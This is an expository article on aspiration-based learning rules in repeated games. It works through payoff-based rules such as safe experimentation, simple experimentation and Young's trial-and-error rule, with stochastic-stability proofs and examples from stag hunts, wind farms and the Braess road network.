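# Aspiration-Based Learning in Games: How Simple Satisfaction Rules Reach Efficient Outcomes

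## The problem: reaching a good joint outcome from one's own payoffs alone

Aspiration-based learning is a family of simple rules for making repeated decisions when the results also depend on what other people or machines choose. A player who follows such a rule has a standard for what counts as good enough, repeats what it has been doing while its results meet that standard, and tries something else when they fall short. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what everyone does. Economists took up these rules in the 1990s to explain how people come to cooperate, and control engineers later adapted them for machines that cannot communicate. Both groups want to know how good a joint outcome the players can reach when each knows only its own choices and results.

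### The setting

A game has n players, each with a finite set of actions. An action profile a consists of one action from each player, and it gives each player i a payoff U_i(a), which much of this literature scales to lie between 0 and 1. The players play the same game repeatedly and choose their actions simultaneously in each period. Each player then observes only its own payoff, not the others' actions or payoffs, and does not know the function U_i.

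A learning rule for this setting turns a player's own history of actions and payoffs into probabilities for its next action. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, call such a rule completely uncoupled. Under a rule that is only uncoupled, a player also knows its own payoff function and sees everyone's actions, but does not know the others' payoff functions. That player can work out what another action would have earned, while a completely uncoupled player has to try the action, which may change everyone else's payoffs. Because the others are learning at the same time, an action that gave a high payoff earlier may not do so now.

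Wind farms are the standard engineering case. A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves slower air for the turbines behind it, so turbines that each maximize their own output do not maximize the output of the farm. Marden and colleagues give two reasons why a turbine cannot simply compute its part in the best plan. It has no channel through which to learn the other turbines' settings, and engineers understand the aerodynamics too poorly to write total power as a function of those settings. The usual remedy is to score each turbine by its marginal contribution, the farm's power with the turbine running minus the farm's power with it off. Nobody can calculate that difference without the missing aerodynamic model. What a turbine can do is measure its own output, and if that output is its payoff, the sum of the payoffs is exactly the power of the farm. (The argument takes the wind itself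 as steady, which is generous.)

Wireless networks raise the same difficulty. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) gives two examples. In one, users share a radio channel and must take turns because simultaneous transmissions collide. In the other, nodes must choose their own links so that the whole network stays connected at little cost.

Economists study aspiration rules as hypotheses about how people behave. Standard theory assumes that people maximize, which takes a good deal of knowledge and calculation. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) instead studies people who judge their experience against an aspiration level and adapt, which takes less information and reasoning. This hypothesis about behaviour could be false, whereas an engineer can build the rule into a turbine and needs to know only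 whether it works.

### Equilibria and classes of games

A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile a* at which no player could earn more by changing only its own action. In symbols, U_i(a*) ≥ U_i(a_i′, a*_−i) for every player i and every alternative action a_i′, where a*_−i denotes the other players' actions in a*. A better reply is a change of action by one player that raises its payoff while the others keep their actions fixed. An improvement path is a sequence of better replies made one at a time.

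Most guarantees for learning rules hold only in games where improvement paths can lead to a pure Nash equilibrium. The broadest such class is weakly acyclic games, which *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) defines as games in which, from every profile, at least one improvement path ends at a pure Nash equilibrium. Other paths may cycle. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic. One player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always has a better reply and no improvement path ends.

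Potential games are more orderly because they have a single function φ of the action profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Every better reply therefore increases φ. In a finite game φ takes only finitely many values, so every improvement path must end at an equilibrium. An identical-interest game is the special case in which all players receive the same payoff at every profile, and that common payoff serves as φ.

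The equilibrium at the end of the path may still be a bad one. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma therefore study coordination games with a set of desirable profiles, each of which pays every player at least as much as any profile outside the set. From any profile that is neither desirable nor an equilibrium, some player has a better reply that hurts nobody else. From any equilibrium outside the desirable set, the players can deviate one after another in some order such that, at each stage, everyone who has deviated and the next player in line earn less than they did at the equilibrium. This last condition lets dissatisfaction spread from player to player until they abandon the bad equilibrium.

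In their network game, for example, a node earns 1 for every other node whose messages can reach it and pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, for each link it sets up. Three nodes in a ring, each setting up a link to one neighbour, earn 2 − c apiece. A star is also an equilibrium, but its middle node pays for two links and earns only 2 − 2c.

Interdependence concerns information rather than incentives. A game is interdependent if, at every action profile, any group that leaves out at least one player can change its actions in a way that alters the payoff of someone outside the group. When players observe only their own payoffs, this condition ensures that such a group can always affect what someone outside it observes. Marden and colleagues use the following game to show what goes wrong without interdependence. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff is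 listed first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| **B** | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The row player earns 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B whatever the column player does. The total payoff is largest at (B,B), where it is 1.0, but a dissatisfied column player cannot give the row player a reason to switch from A to B. The rule that Marden and colleagues designed to maximize the total can therefore end up at (A,A), where the total is 0.75. A game that splits into two groups with no effect on each other also fails the definition, but this is harmless because each group can solve its own game.

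### Four meanings of "efficient"

The literature uses the word "efficient" for at least four different targets, and a prisoner's dilemma pulls them apart. These are the payoffs that Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use throughout:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Action A is cooperation and B is defection. B gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (0.8 rather than 0.5 if the other plays A, and 0.2 rather than 0 if the other plays B), so (B,B) is the only equilibrium.

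A profile is *Pareto-efficient* if no other profile makes some player better off without making another worse off. This is an easy standard to meet, since three of the four cells qualify, including the lopsided (A,B) and (B,A). Chasparis's 2025 definition is even weaker, because it excludes a profile only when another profile is strictly better for every player.

A *payoff-dominant* profile gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other profile. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because the row player's payoff is highest at (B,A) and the column player's is highest at (A,B).

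A *welfare-maximizing* profile has the largest sum of payoffs, W(a) = U₁(a) + … + Uₙ(a). In this game it is (A,A), which totals 1.0, while the other three profiles total 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. (A,A) is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain 0.3 by switching to B.

An *efficient Nash equilibrium* is the pure equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. Here (B,B) is the only pure equilibrium, so it is the efficient one, even though its total is the smallest in the table.

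A rule that provably finds the best equilibrium and a rule that provably maximizes welfare will therefore lead the same two players to opposite corners of this game. A welfare maximum is always Pareto-efficient, but a Pareto-efficient outcome need not maximize welfare. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* proves the stronger property, welfare maximization, despite its title. Adding payoffs makes sense when they are measured in megawatts, but it is much less clear that it does when they represent two people's satisfaction. The conflict between the two goals disappears only when a payoff-dominant profile exists, because no player can do better under any other profile, which makes it Pareto-efficient, welfare-maximizing and an equilibrium.

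### The stag hunt, and where ordinary reinforcement goes wrong

Even then the players may not find it. The standard illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together (action A) or settle for hares (action B):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria, because a player who switches actions alone drops from 0.5 to 0.3 at (A,A) and from 0.4 to 0.1 at (B,B). (A,A) is payoff-dominant, since 0.5 is the highest payoff in the table. The game also satisfies every condition discussed so far: it is interdependent, and it is a coordination game with (A,A) as the desirable profile. At (A,B), both players gain if the column player switches to A. If one player switches at (B,B), both get less than 0.4.

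A is the riskier choice. Against a partner who flips a coin, A earns 0.30 on average and B earns 0.35, and A becomes the better choice only when the partner chooses it more than 60 per cent of the time. Game theorists call (B,B) the *risk-dominant* equilibrium for this reason. In a symmetric two-by-two game, this is the equilibrium where a player loses more by switching alone, and here the loss is 0.3 at (B,B) and 0.2 at (A,A). The stag hunt is also a potential game, with potential φ equal to 0.2 at (A,A), 0.3 at (B,B) and 0 in the other two cells. A method that maximises φ therefore ends at (B,B), the worse equilibrium.

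Ordinary reinforcement learning does much the same. In the version that Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, analysed, each player carries a strategy x, a list of probabilities for its actions. It draws an action from x, except that with a small probability λ it trembles and picks at random. It then shifts x towards the action it has just played, in proportion to the payoff u:

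x ← x + s · u · (e − x),

where s is the step size and e is the strategy that plays this action for certain. With two equally likely actions, s = 0.1 and a payoff of 0.5, the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

In his later paper, Chasparis analyzed this rule in the stag hunt above with all payoffs multiplied by ten, which under this rule is the same as making the step size ten times larger. As trembles become rare and steps small, play spends nearly all its time at (B,B). In his simulations, too, (A,A) remained infrequent however long the runs lasted, with or without noise in the payoffs. The likely reason is that the formula strengthens an action after every positive payoff. A player who strays from (A,A) to B receives 0.3, which moderately strengthens B because the rule doesn't compare that payoff with the 0.5 the player was earning just before. A player who strays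 from (B,B) to A receives 0.1, which barely strengthens A.

Convergence was also hard to prove. Chasparis's 2017 survey of the field found that convergence results for this type of reinforcement relied on a potential function whose derivatives had to meet conditions that are practically impossible to check with more than two players. The results for the closely related learning automata covered zero-sum and identical-interest games. There were already guarantees for rules that compare payoffs with a standard, and these held for many players in far more general games.

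### Satisficing, from Simon to the two-player models

The idea of such a standard goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, meaning that they search only until they find an option that meets their aspiration level. In a repeated game, this becomes win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats an action if its payoff reached the aspiration level and switches if the payoff fell short.

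A fixed aspiration level can lead players to cooperate, but it can fail if it is too low or too high. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma aspire to 0.4. At (B,B) each earns 0.2, so both switch to A, where they earn 0.5 and are satisfied. From (A,B) the row player earns nothing and switches to B, and the pair then moves from (B,B) to (A,A). They therefore cooperate within two periods from any start, even though (A,A) is not an equilibrium. If they aspire to 0.1 instead, mutual defection satisfies them and they stay there. If they aspire to 0.6, even mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy them, and they alternate between (A,A) and (B,B) forever.

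In the stag hunt, players can also get stuck in a cycle. If both have aspirations of 0.45 and start at (A,B), both are dissatisfied and switch. This takes them to (B,A), where both are dissatisfied again, so they keep switching forever. If each dissatisfied player instead switches only with some probability, eventually one will switch while the other stays, which breaks the cycle.

The models of the 1990s grew out of these two repairs, randomness in switching and an explanation of where the aspiration level comes from. An early example is Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (1994). *Satisficing leads to cooperation in mutual interests games* (1997) showed that when the players' interests coincide, a high enough initial aspiration together with certain trembles leads to the outcome best for both with probability close to one. The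 initial aspiration itself still has to be explained.

*Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1996) presents the model that later work built on, in which experience sets each player's aspiration. Two players face the prisoner's dilemma, and each switches action only if its last payoff fell below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The aspiration moves with the payoffs the player receives and occasionally receives a small random shock. When aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. The journal version by Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) extended this to two-by-two games of coordination and common interest. The result is more surprising than cooperation sustained by threats and promises, because neither player aims at cooperation or knows that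 the other exists.

Whether play reaches an efficient outcome depends on the details of the model. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, studied a related process and found that it can settle either at a Pareto-efficient profile or at a *protected* Nash equilibrium, in which neither player loses if the other deviates. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is protected, since if one player switches to cooperation, the other's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Players with the wrong initial aspirations can therefore remain there. The (B,B) equilibrium of the stag hunt is not protected, because one player's deviation lowers the other's payoff by 0.1.

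All of this work dealt with two players, and much of it with only two actions. Rules for many players appeared from about 2009. When Chasparis and colleagues extended the 1998 model to more than two players, they also had to correct part of it.

### Stochastic stability and resistance trees

Players who occasionally experiment or make mistakes never settle permanently on one outcome, so a guarantee about them has to describe how much time they spend at each outcome. Nearly every proof in this field uses the same tool, which the game theorist H. Peyton Young brought into economics in 1993.

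A learning rule turns the repeated game into a Markov process, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. A state records what the players have stored, such as their baselines, moods or aspiration levels. Without experiments, the process eventually falls into a *recurrence class*, a set of states that it cannot leave and within which it keeps returning to every state. There are usually many such classes, and which one the process enters depends on its starting state and on chance. When players experiment, at a rate set by the exploration parameter ε, the process can move from any class to any other. It then has a single long-run distribution, which gives the share of time spent in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero.

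To find these states without solving for the whole distribution, count how unlikely each move is. A transition has resistance r if its probability is of order ε to the power r. A step that needs no experiment has resistance 0; if an experiment has probability ε, a step that needs two at once has resistance 2. Resistances add up along a path, and the resistance from one class to another is that of the easiest path between them. Take three classes X, Y and Z with these resistances:

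| From | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 3 | 4 |
| **Y** | 4 | – | 1 |
| **Z** | 4 | 2 | – |

A tree rooted at Z gives each of the other classes exactly one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to Z. There are three such trees. X and Y can both point straight at Z (4 + 1 = 5), X can go through Y (3 + 1 = 4), or Y can go through X (4 + 4 = 8). The smallest sum, 4, is the *stochastic potential* of Z. The stochastic potential of X is 5, from the tree Y → Z → X, and that of Y is also 5, from the tree in which X and Z both point straight at Y. By Young's theorem, as Marden and colleagues and Shah and Marden both restate it, the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the classes with the smallest stochastic potential, which here is only Z.

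X is the hardest class to leave, since its easiest exit has resistance 3, compared with 2 for Z. X is still not selected because it is so hard to enter that the process seldom visits it, even though each visit is long. The theory requires whole trees because looking only at a state's exits can give the wrong answer.

The theorem follows from an exact formula for finite Markov chains, which Chasparis takes from Freidlin and Wentzell. The long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it, where each tree contributes the product of its transition probabilities. If those probabilities are powers of ε, each product is ε raised to the resistance of the tree, and for small ε the terms with the smallest exponent dominate the sum. In the example, if we treat each class as a single state and each transition probability as exactly ε raised to its resistance, the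 sum for Z is ε⁴ + ε⁵ + ε⁸, while the sums for X and Y have leading terms of ε⁵. The process then spends 83 per cent of the time in Z at ε = 0.1 and 98 per cent at ε = 0.01.

For a second example, suppose the players in the stag hunt follow a simple rule of imperfect improvement. In each period, one randomly chosen player considers switching actions. The player switches if the other action has a higher payoff, and switches with probability ε^d if its payoff is lower by d. (The player must know the payoff of an action not taken, so this rule is not completely uncoupled.) Without mistakes, the two recurrence classes are (A,A) and (B,B). Moving from (A,A) to (B,B) takes one mistake that lowers the player's payoff by 0.2, and moving back takes one that lowers it by 0.3. With two classes, each tree is a single arrow, so the stochastic potential is 0.2 for (B,B) and 0.3 for (A,A). The risk-dominant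 equilibrium, (B,B), is stable because it has the lower potential.

The margin is small, though. At ε = 0.01 the process still spends 30 per cent of its time at (A,A) and only 47 per cent at (B,B). ε has to fall to about one in ten billion before the process spends 90 per cent of its time at (B,B). Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the limit as ε approaches zero, and when the competing resistances are close, that behaviour can differ greatly from what happens at any value of ε that someone would use.

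## Baseline rules: keep the best action found and experiment now and then

The simplest completely uncoupled rules give each player a baseline action and a baseline payoff. The player repeats the baseline action in most periods, experiments occasionally, and keeps a new action if its payoff exceeds the baseline. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) presents two such rules for players who measure their payoffs exactly, and a third that averages noisy payoffs over long stretches of play. How the first two rules update the baseline payoff determines which games each can handle. Under the first, safe experimentation, the baseline payoff can only rise. Under the second, simple experimentation, it also falls when other players' moves make the baseline action less rewarding.

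### Safe experimentation

Every player starts with a random action, which becomes its baseline action, and stores the payoff it earns as its baseline payoff. Each later period has three steps.

1. With probability 1 − ε the player plays its baseline action. With probability ε it draws an action at random from its whole set. (The draw can return the baseline action, so a player with two actions really departs from its baseline with probability ε/2.)
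2. The player compares the payoff it receives with the highest payoff it has received so far.
3. If the new payoff is strictly higher, the player stores it, and the action it has just played becomes its baseline action. Otherwise both stay as they were.

A player that did not experiment follows the same steps. If someone else's move lifts its payoff above the old record, it keeps its action and raises the record. If the move lowers its payoff, it changes neither.

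The guarantee covers identical-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff. For any probability p below 1, if ε is small enough, then in every sufficiently late period the players have at least probability p of choosing a profile that maximizes their common payoff. Such a profile is a Nash equilibrium and a welfare maximum.

The proof is short and needs no resistance trees. In any period, the probability that all n players draw their parts of an optimal profile at once is at least (ε/|A₁|) × … × (ε/|Aₙ|), where |A_i| is the number of actions player i has. This bound is small but does not shrink over time, so the players are certain to hit on an optimal profile eventually. Because they share one payoff, they all set a new record in the same period, and each stores its own part of the same profile. No later payoff can beat that record, so the baselines never change again. From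 then on, all players play their baseline actions with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which exceeds p when ε is small enough.

The players can also let ε shrink over time, provided it shrinks slowly enough that they are still certain to find the optimum. Marden and colleagues suggest ε = (1/t)^(1/n) in period t with n players. After a million periods, ε falls to 0.1 per cent with two players but is still 87 per cent with a hundred.

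Engineers can sometimes create an identical-interest game by giving every machine the same payoff. For example, a wind farm can broadcast its total power to all its turbines, and each turbine can use that total as its payoff. Engineers have proposed safe experimentation for wind farms set up this way. The turbines need this shared signal but no model of the aerodynamics.

When interests differ, the rule can fail badly. Suppose two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which:

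| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |

If they start at (A,A), a player who experiments alone earns zero, and neither baseline changes. Eventually both experiment in the same period and play (B,B). The column player's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so it stores B. The row player's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so it keeps A. The baseline profile is now (A,B), where both earn zero. Each player's record payoff is 0.6, the most either can ever earn, so neither baseline will change again. The players end up at (A,B) from every starting profile, even though the game has two equilibria in which both earn positive payoffs.

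### Simple experimentation

Simple experimentation avoids this trap by keeping the baseline payoff up to date. Players choose actions exactly as before, but update their baselines differently:

| What the player did | Baseline action | Baseline payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Experimented and earned more than its baseline payoff | The new action | The new payoff |
| Experimented and earned the same or less | Unchanged | Unchanged |
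| Did not experiment | Unchanged | The payoff just received, higher or lower |

The last row lets the two players leave (A,B). After one period without experiments, both baseline payoffs drop to zero. The next player to experiment alone earns 0.4 and adopts the new action, which brings the pair to an equilibrium. Young's lecture slides, *Strategic Learning* (2016), give a shorter version of the rule in which players who did not experiment keep their old baseline payoff. Taken literally, that version can leave the players stuck at (A,B), as safe experimentation does.

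The guarantee now extends to all weakly acyclic games, but it is weaker. For any p below 1, if ε is small enough, in every sufficiently late period the players choose some pure Nash equilibrium with probability at least p. Young (2008) points out in *Learning by Trial and Error* that play need not converge. Even the baselines can now move from one equilibrium to another.

The proof uses resistance trees and depends on how many experiments it takes to change the baseline profile. A state is settled if every player's baseline payoff equals what the player earns at the baseline profile. An unsettled state becomes settled after one period without experiments, with zero resistance. A settled state lasts until somebody experiments. Each action profile therefore has exactly one recurrence class.

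If the baseline profile is not an equilibrium, weak acyclicity guarantees an improvement path to one. The players can follow this path by experimenting one at a time, and each step has resistance 1. At each step, the mover earns more and adopts its new action, while the others update their baseline payoffs, so the state is settled again before the next step.

Leaving an equilibrium is harder. A lone experimenter gains nothing there and drops the new action. Its experiment may disturb the others' baseline payoffs, but a single quiet period restores them. Changing the baseline profile requires a second experiment, either at the same time as the first or before that quiet period, so the resistance is at least 2.

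Any tree rooted at a non-equilibrium can be changed into a tree rooted at an equilibrium with a smaller total resistance. An improvement path of L steps leads from the original root to an equilibrium, and adding its arrows adds resistance L. Deleting the old arrows that leave the L profiles the path visits after the root removes at least L + 1, because the arrow from the equilibrium had resistance at least 2 and each of the other L − 1 had at least 1. So no non-equilibrium has the smallest stochastic potential, and play concentrates on equilibria as ε shrinks.

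Weak acyclicity is a mild requirement, at least for games drawn at random. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied games without payoff ties that have at least one pure equilibrium. They call such a game connected if players making best responses one at a time can reach every pure equilibrium from any non-equilibrium profile. A connected game is always weakly acyclic. As the number of actions grows, the share of games that are not connected approaches about 1.3 per cent with three players and 0.002 per cent with four, and it vanishes as the number of players grows. Johnston and colleagues conclude that rules such as simple experimentation lead to equilibrium in nearly all large games that have one. Real games are not random draws, however, and a road network has far more structure than a table of random numbers. Connectedness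 also has a drawback, since it allows players to reach the worst equilibrium as well as the best.

### Which equilibrium? Two hunters and three

The proof compares equilibria with non-equilibria but doesn't compare equilibria with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple experimentation leads to mutual defection because it is the only equilibrium. The stag hunt is a better test because it has two equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B). Both hunters earn 0.5 at (A,A) and 0.4 at (B,B). When their choices differ, the one playing A earns 0.1 and the other earns 0.3.

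Suppose both hunters start at (B,B) under safe experimentation. If one tries A alone, it earns 0.1 and goes back to B, while its partner ignores the drop to 0.3. If both try A in the same period, both earn 0.5 and adopt it. A joint trial has probability ε²/4 per period, so at ε = 0.01 the average wait is 40,000 periods. Both hunters keep A as their baseline action from then on, because no payoff exceeds 0.5. The stag hunt is not an identical-interest game, so the theorem does not cover it, but the proof still works because each hunter earns its highest payoff only at (A,A).

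Under simple experimentation, the move from (B,B) to (A,A) requires the same two simultaneous experiments. The way back takes three single ones:

1. The row player tries B, earns 0.3 instead of 0.5, and rejects it. The column player, still on A, earns 0.1 and lowers its baseline payoff to 0.1.
2. In the next period the column player tries B and earns 0.3. That beats 0.1, so it adopts B, and the baseline profile becomes (A,B).
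3. The row player, now earning 0.1, tries B again, earns 0.4 and adopts it.

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are stochastically stable, even though it takes two experiments to move from (B,B) to (A,A) and three to go back. The first two of those three experiments must come in consecutive periods, but the third can come at any time, because (A,B) is a settled state where the players can wait. In the tree calculation, both equilibria have stochastic potential 4. For (A,A), this is 2 for the arrow from (B,B) plus 1 for the arrow from each of the two mixed profiles. For (B,B), it is 2 for the arrow from (A,A) to a mixed profile plus 1 for the arrow from each mixed profile to (B,B).

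Under simple experimentation with small ε, the pair also spends about half its time at each equilibrium. Either hunter can be the first to experiment, so the pair leaves (A,A) for a mixed profile with probability about ε²/2 per period. From there, the next experiment is equally likely to take them back to (A,A) or on to (B,B). The effective rate from (A,A) to (B,B) is therefore ε²/4, the same as in the other direction.

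With more hunters, the rule can do worse. Suppose a stag takes three hunters, so that A yields 0.5 if all three choose it and 0.1 otherwise, while B always yields 0.4. To leave the all-B equilibrium, all three must experiment in the same period, which has resistance 3. Leaving the all-A equilibrium still takes only two experiments in a row, after which the remaining hunters can switch to B one at a time. Each of the six mixed profiles adds 1 to either tree, so the stochastic potential is 8 for all-B and 9 for all-A. Only all-B, the worse equilibrium, is therefore stable, and at ε = 0.01 the hunters spend roughly 0.1 per cent of their time at all-A. Safe experimentation would have brought them to all-A and kept them there.

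*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) lists the baseline rules among those that reach efficient equilibria in certain coordination and weakly acyclic games. Safe experimentation does reach them in identical-interest games, but simple experimentation does not in the stag hunt, the paper's own example.

### A thousand drivers

Marden and colleagues tried simple experimentation on the road network of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. A thousand vehicles travel from the same start to the same finish. Each of the two main routes has a narrow road, where the delay is k/1000 if k vehicles use it, and a wide road, where the delay is always 1. A middle road with no delay connects the two routes, so a driver can take both narrow roads and neither wide one. If everyone does this, each driver's delay is 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 2,000.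 Nobody gains by switching to a main route, which would also take 2. If half the vehicles took each main route instead, each driver's delay would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the total would be 1,500.

The simulated drivers knew only their own past routes and delays, and they experimented at a rate of ε = 0.25 per cent. Over 10,000 rounds, nearly all of them moved to the equilibrium route through the middle road, which has a total delay of 2,000. With four possible routes and a thousand drivers, though, about two drivers are off their baseline route in an average round, and all thousand are on their baseline routes in only about 15 per cent of rounds. The drivers would need a much smaller ε to play an exact equilibrium with high probability, as in the theorem.

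To reduce the total delay, Marden and colleagues changed the payoffs and left the rule alone. On a road with k vehicles, where c(k) is the delay, each driver pays a toll of

(k − 1) · [c(k) − c(k − 1)],

which is the extra delay that one vehicle causes the other k − 1. With these tolls, the total delay with a minus sign in front becomes the potential function of the game, so the traffic pattern with the least delay is an equilibrium. In the simulation the vehicles split about evenly between the main routes, and the total delay fell to about 1,500. The drivers themselves gain almost nothing unless they get the toll money back. Each now bears a delay of 1.5 and a toll of 0.499, which together come to almost exactly the 2 they bore before.

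The drivers still don't need to know the network, but whoever sets the tolls must know how delay depends on traffic on every road. In other networks, the tolls may also leave worse equilibria alongside the best one, and drivers who use simple experimentation may settle on one of those.

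## Trial-and-error learning: four moods that find an equilibrium, and a version that finds the best one

Simple experimentation works when single-player improvements can lead to an equilibrium. Some games have an equilibrium that no improvement path reaches from certain starting points:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |
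| **C** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C,C). In the four top-left cells, the players are in effect playing matching pennies. In each cell, one player earns 0.2 and can gain by switching between A and B, but neither gains by trying C alone. Under simple experimentation, players who start in these cells cycle through them until both try C in the same period. Leaving the cycle this way takes two experiments, and so does leaving (C,C). The cycle and the equilibrium therefore have the same stochastic potential, and the players keep returning to the cycle however small ε is.

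Young's 2009 trial-and-error rule finds the equilibrium in games like this one. It distinguishes between active and passive errors. A player makes an active error when it tries an action that turns out to be no better than its usual one. It makes a passive error when it keeps its usual action after another player's move has lowered that action's payoff. Under simple experimentation, a player responds to a passive error only by lowering its baseline payoff, but under Young's rule, it starts to search at random if its payoff stays down.

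### The four moods

Each player stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is content, hopeful, watchful or discontent. A content player repeats its baseline action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise experiments with one of its other actions, chosen at random. Hopeful and watchful players always repeat the baseline action. After each period, the player compares its payoff with its baseline payoff and updates its mood:

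| Current mood | Payoff below baseline | Payoff equal to baseline | Payoff above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, did not experiment | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content, with the new payoff as baseline |
| Content, experimented | Content | Content | Content, with the new action and payoff as baselines |

Wherever the table doesn't mention new baselines, the player keeps its old ones.

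A discontent player ignores its baseline action and draws at random from all its actions each period. After each draw, it becomes content with some probability. If it does, that period's action and payoff become its new baselines. The probability of becoming content may depend in any way on the new payoff and the old baseline payoff, as long as it stays between fixed bounds above 0 and below 1. The proof doesn't require higher payoffs to make contentment more likely, though that would be natural.

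In the game above, suppose the players are content at (A,A) and the column player tries B. It earns 0.8 instead of 0.2 and adopts B. The row player's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and after two periods it becomes discontent and picks among A, B and C at random. If the row player then plays B or C twice in a row, the column player's payoff falls for two periods and it becomes discontent too. With both choosing at random, they may play (C,C) and become content there in the same period. The chance of each later step stays well above zero as ε shrinks, so reaching the equilibrium takes only one experiment, while leaving it still takes two.

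### Why a player waits before reacting

The hopeful and watchful moods keep a player from reacting to another player's one-off experiment. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters are content at (A,A), each earning 0.5. The row player tries B, earns 0.3 and rejects it. Meanwhile, the column player's payoff drops to 0.1, which makes it watchful. The row player returns to A in the next period, so the column player earns 0.5 again and becomes content. If players became discontent after a single bad period, the column player would be searching at random by then. One experiment could then move play away from an equilibrium, and equilibria would be no harder to leave than other profiles.

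Players are equally cautious when their payoffs rise. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 0.2. If the row player tries cooperation once, the column player earns 0.8 for that period. If the column player immediately adopted 0.8 as its baseline, it would treat the return to 0.2 as a loss and soon become discontent. A hopeful player instead waits to see whether the higher payoff lasts, and keeps its old baseline if it doesn't.

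Waiting one period is the simplest choice, and Young notes that any fixed number of periods would work. Waiting doesn't protect an equilibrium completely, because a player can by chance make the same experiment twice in a row, which has resistance 2.

### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem covers interdependent games with at least one pure Nash equilibrium. Making ε small enough brings the long-run share of periods that players spend at a pure equilibrium as close to 100 per cent as desired. Any game without payoff ties is interdependent, so the guarantee holds for almost every game that has a pure equilibrium. The gain over simple experimentation is smaller than this suggests, because the results of Johnston and colleagues imply that nearly all large random games with a pure equilibrium are already weakly acyclic.

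The proof must show that the players can get from any other state to an equilibrium without ever needing two experiments at once or in close succession. Suppose everyone is content at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Some player has a better reply, tries it with a probability of order ε, and adopts it. If nobody else loses by this, at least one baseline payoff has risen and none has fallen. The game has finitely many payoffs, so this can happen only finitely many times before the players reach an equilibrium or one player's improvement hurts another.

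Once one player's payoff has fallen, no more experiments are needed. That player becomes watchful and then discontent, and its random search can spread discontent to everyone else. Interdependence guarantees that the discontent players can always change the payoff of someone outside their group. If they can lower it, doing so for two periods is enough to make the outsider discontent. If they can only raise it, they do so for two periods, until the outsider has stored the higher payoff as its baseline, and then return to their earlier actions for two periods. The outsider is now discontent with what it used to earn. Young compares this to the story of a rabbi who tells an unhappy peasant to take a goat into his house. When the goat leaves, the peasant is delighted with the house he had before. Here the effect is reversed, because the player loses a temporary improvement instead of a temporary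 nuisance.

The discontent players draw actions at random, and the proof requires only that the probability of the right draws doesn't shrink with ε. When all players are discontent, the probability that they draw an equilibrium profile and become content with it together doesn't shrink with ε either. Every non-equilibrium state therefore has a route to an equilibrium on which no step has a resistance above 1, while changing the baselines at an equilibrium has a resistance of at least 2. Rearranging trees as in the proof for simple experimentation then rules out every state that is not an equilibrium.

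Without interdependence, the argument can fail. Young gives a game in which a third player always earns the same payoff and chooses which of two payoff tables the other two play. One table contains an equilibrium, while best replies cycle in the other. If the third player starts out content with the table that cycles, no experiment can improve its payoff and nothing the others do can change its mood, so it never switches and the others never reach an equilibrium. Young proves that with only two players, the guarantee holds without interdependence. If two players are caught in a cycle of best replies, each player's payoff must fall at some point in the cycle, and those losses are enough to start the search.

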